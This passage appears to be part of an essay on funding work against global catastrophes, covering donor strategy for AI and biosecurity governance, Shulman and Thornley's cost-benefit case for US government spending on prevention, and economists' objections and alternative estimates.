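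Progress in governance also tends to come all at once. *against neglectedness* uses the term "clustered value" for problems where partial progress achieves little until someone finishes the job. For example, diplomats worked for six years on an inspection protocol for biological weapons, but the talks collapsed in 2001 and the world had no more inspectors than before. A donor who judged such work every year would see no results for a long time, and could not tell a project close to success from one making no progress.

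Successful governance work can move far more money than the donor gave. The Carnegie Corporation, an American foundation, funded the Harvard research behind the Nunn-Lugar programme on Soviet weapons, which could spend up to $400 million in its first year. The foundation cannot take all the credit, because the collapse of the Soviet Union created the opportunity, but the researchers had a plan ready when senators needed one.

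Technical and governance work also depend on each other. A safety method protects people only if developers use it, and a law can require all of them to do so. But a law requiring tests for dangerous behaviour achieves little if the tests are poor. A donor should therefore ask which kind of work is limiting the other. In 2026 Congress had several detailed bills but no agreed way to measure the risk, which is a reason to fund research on measurement. Better tests would not, however, resolve the political disagreement over who should be able to stop a model.

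Policy work is also harder for one large donor to fund. Coefficient Giving notes that politicians care who pays for advice, so a conservative group may need conservative donors and a European group may need European ones. In an appeal for more donors, it estimates that it can usually recommend outside donors AI grants that are two to five times as cost-effective as the last grants its main donors would fund.

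### The ordinary case for government spending

Donors can fund research and advice, but stockpiles and disease surveillance for a whole country need public money. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that the American government should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, even if it gives no weight to future generations. They use the same kind of cost-benefit analysis that the government already applies to road safety.

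Officials estimate how much people will pay to reduce a small risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk, together they would pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. In 2021, the Department of Transportation used $7 million as its lowest figure and $11.8 million as its main one.

Shulman and Thornley propose a package of measures costing less than $400 billion over a decade. They assume that it would lower the chance of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people in that decade by 0.1 percentage points. The rest of the calculation is short:

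1. If such a catastrophe happened, at least five in nine people would die.
2. Among 330 million Americans, the package would therefore save about 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million each, these lives are worth about $1.27 trillion.
4. The benefit might come only after ten years, so they discount it by 7% a year. This leaves $646 billion.

The package passes the test even counting only the benefit to Americans alive today, which is roughly 80% of the total. With less cautious assumptions, including a reduction of 0.5 points, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

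Shulman and Thornley's itemised costs come to about $320 billion, of which roughly 94% is for biological defences. Nuclear and AI measures get up to $10 billion each. Biology's share is larger because its measures are more expensive, not because Shulman and Thornley think it is the greatest danger. A national system for monitoring waste water costs over $10 billion a year to run, while diplomats and safety researchers are comparatively cheap, so a field that should be funded first may still need less money in total.

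The assumed reduction of 0.1 percentage points is the weakest part of the calculation. Shulman and Thornley defend it mainly as a low estimate that the package would plausibly meet or exceed. The package would fail the basic test if the true figure were below about 0.06. They also use Toby Ord's estimates to put the chance of such a catastrophe at 1.85% per decade. If the real risk were a tenth of that, and the package reduced it by the same proportion, the benefit would fall to about $65 billion.

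The biological part has firmer support, and it doesn't depend on a forecast of extinction. By one estimate, Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Lowering the yearly chance of another pandemic that bad by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the biological measures would cost. The world has had about one such pandemic per century, so this would mean cutting the risk by a fifth.

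Some economists object to judging each catastrophe separately. In *Death and Destruction*, Martin and Pindyck (2017) give an example with five possible catastrophes, each worth averting on its own, where it may be best to avert only three. If averting each one took a large share of national income, a country that averted all five would have little left to live on. According to the American Economic Association's summary of their earlier work, each unaddressed catastrophe also changes how much risk people should accept elsewhere. Both points matter most when the sums are huge, but Shulman and Thornley's package would cost little more than 0.1% of American national income a year, and they assess it as a whole.

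Other economists do recommend spending large sums on AI risk. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of his model's scenarios, even with no weight given to future generations. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that a government acting for everyone's benefit would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid the risk, even using the low estimates of Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who doubts the danger.

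These results show how much it would be worth paying for safety if money could buy it. In the United States, 1% of GDP is about $300 billion a year. 80,000 Hours estimates that fewer than 10,000 people worldwide work on reducing AI risks, so this sum would be at least $30 million a year for each of them. Jones notes that the right amount depends on how effective the spending is, which nobody knows at anywhere near this scale.

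Opponents of regulation use cost-benefit analysis to reach the opposite conclusion. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes the argument that AI's benefits are certain while its existential risks are speculative. It replies that under international law, precautions should be cost-effective but need not pass a cost-benefit test. The opponents' argument applies to rules that slow AI down, but hardly at all to Shulman and Thornley's package, which would fund safety research and leave developers free to continue.

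In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost Effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden accept that many measures against catastrophes are probably worth their cost, but question whether preventing extinction deserves special priority over preventing smaller disasters. A government could fund all of these measures without answering that question. The answer would matter more to a donor who had to choose between AI and nuclear policy.

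A programme can pass a cost-benefit test and still not be funded. American agencies use such tests mainly for regulations, while Congress decides most spending by bargaining. Pandemic preparedness makes up much of Shulman and Thornley's package. The Biden administration asked for $88 billion for it over five years, and Congress did not approve the request, although Covid-19 had already killed about a million Americans.
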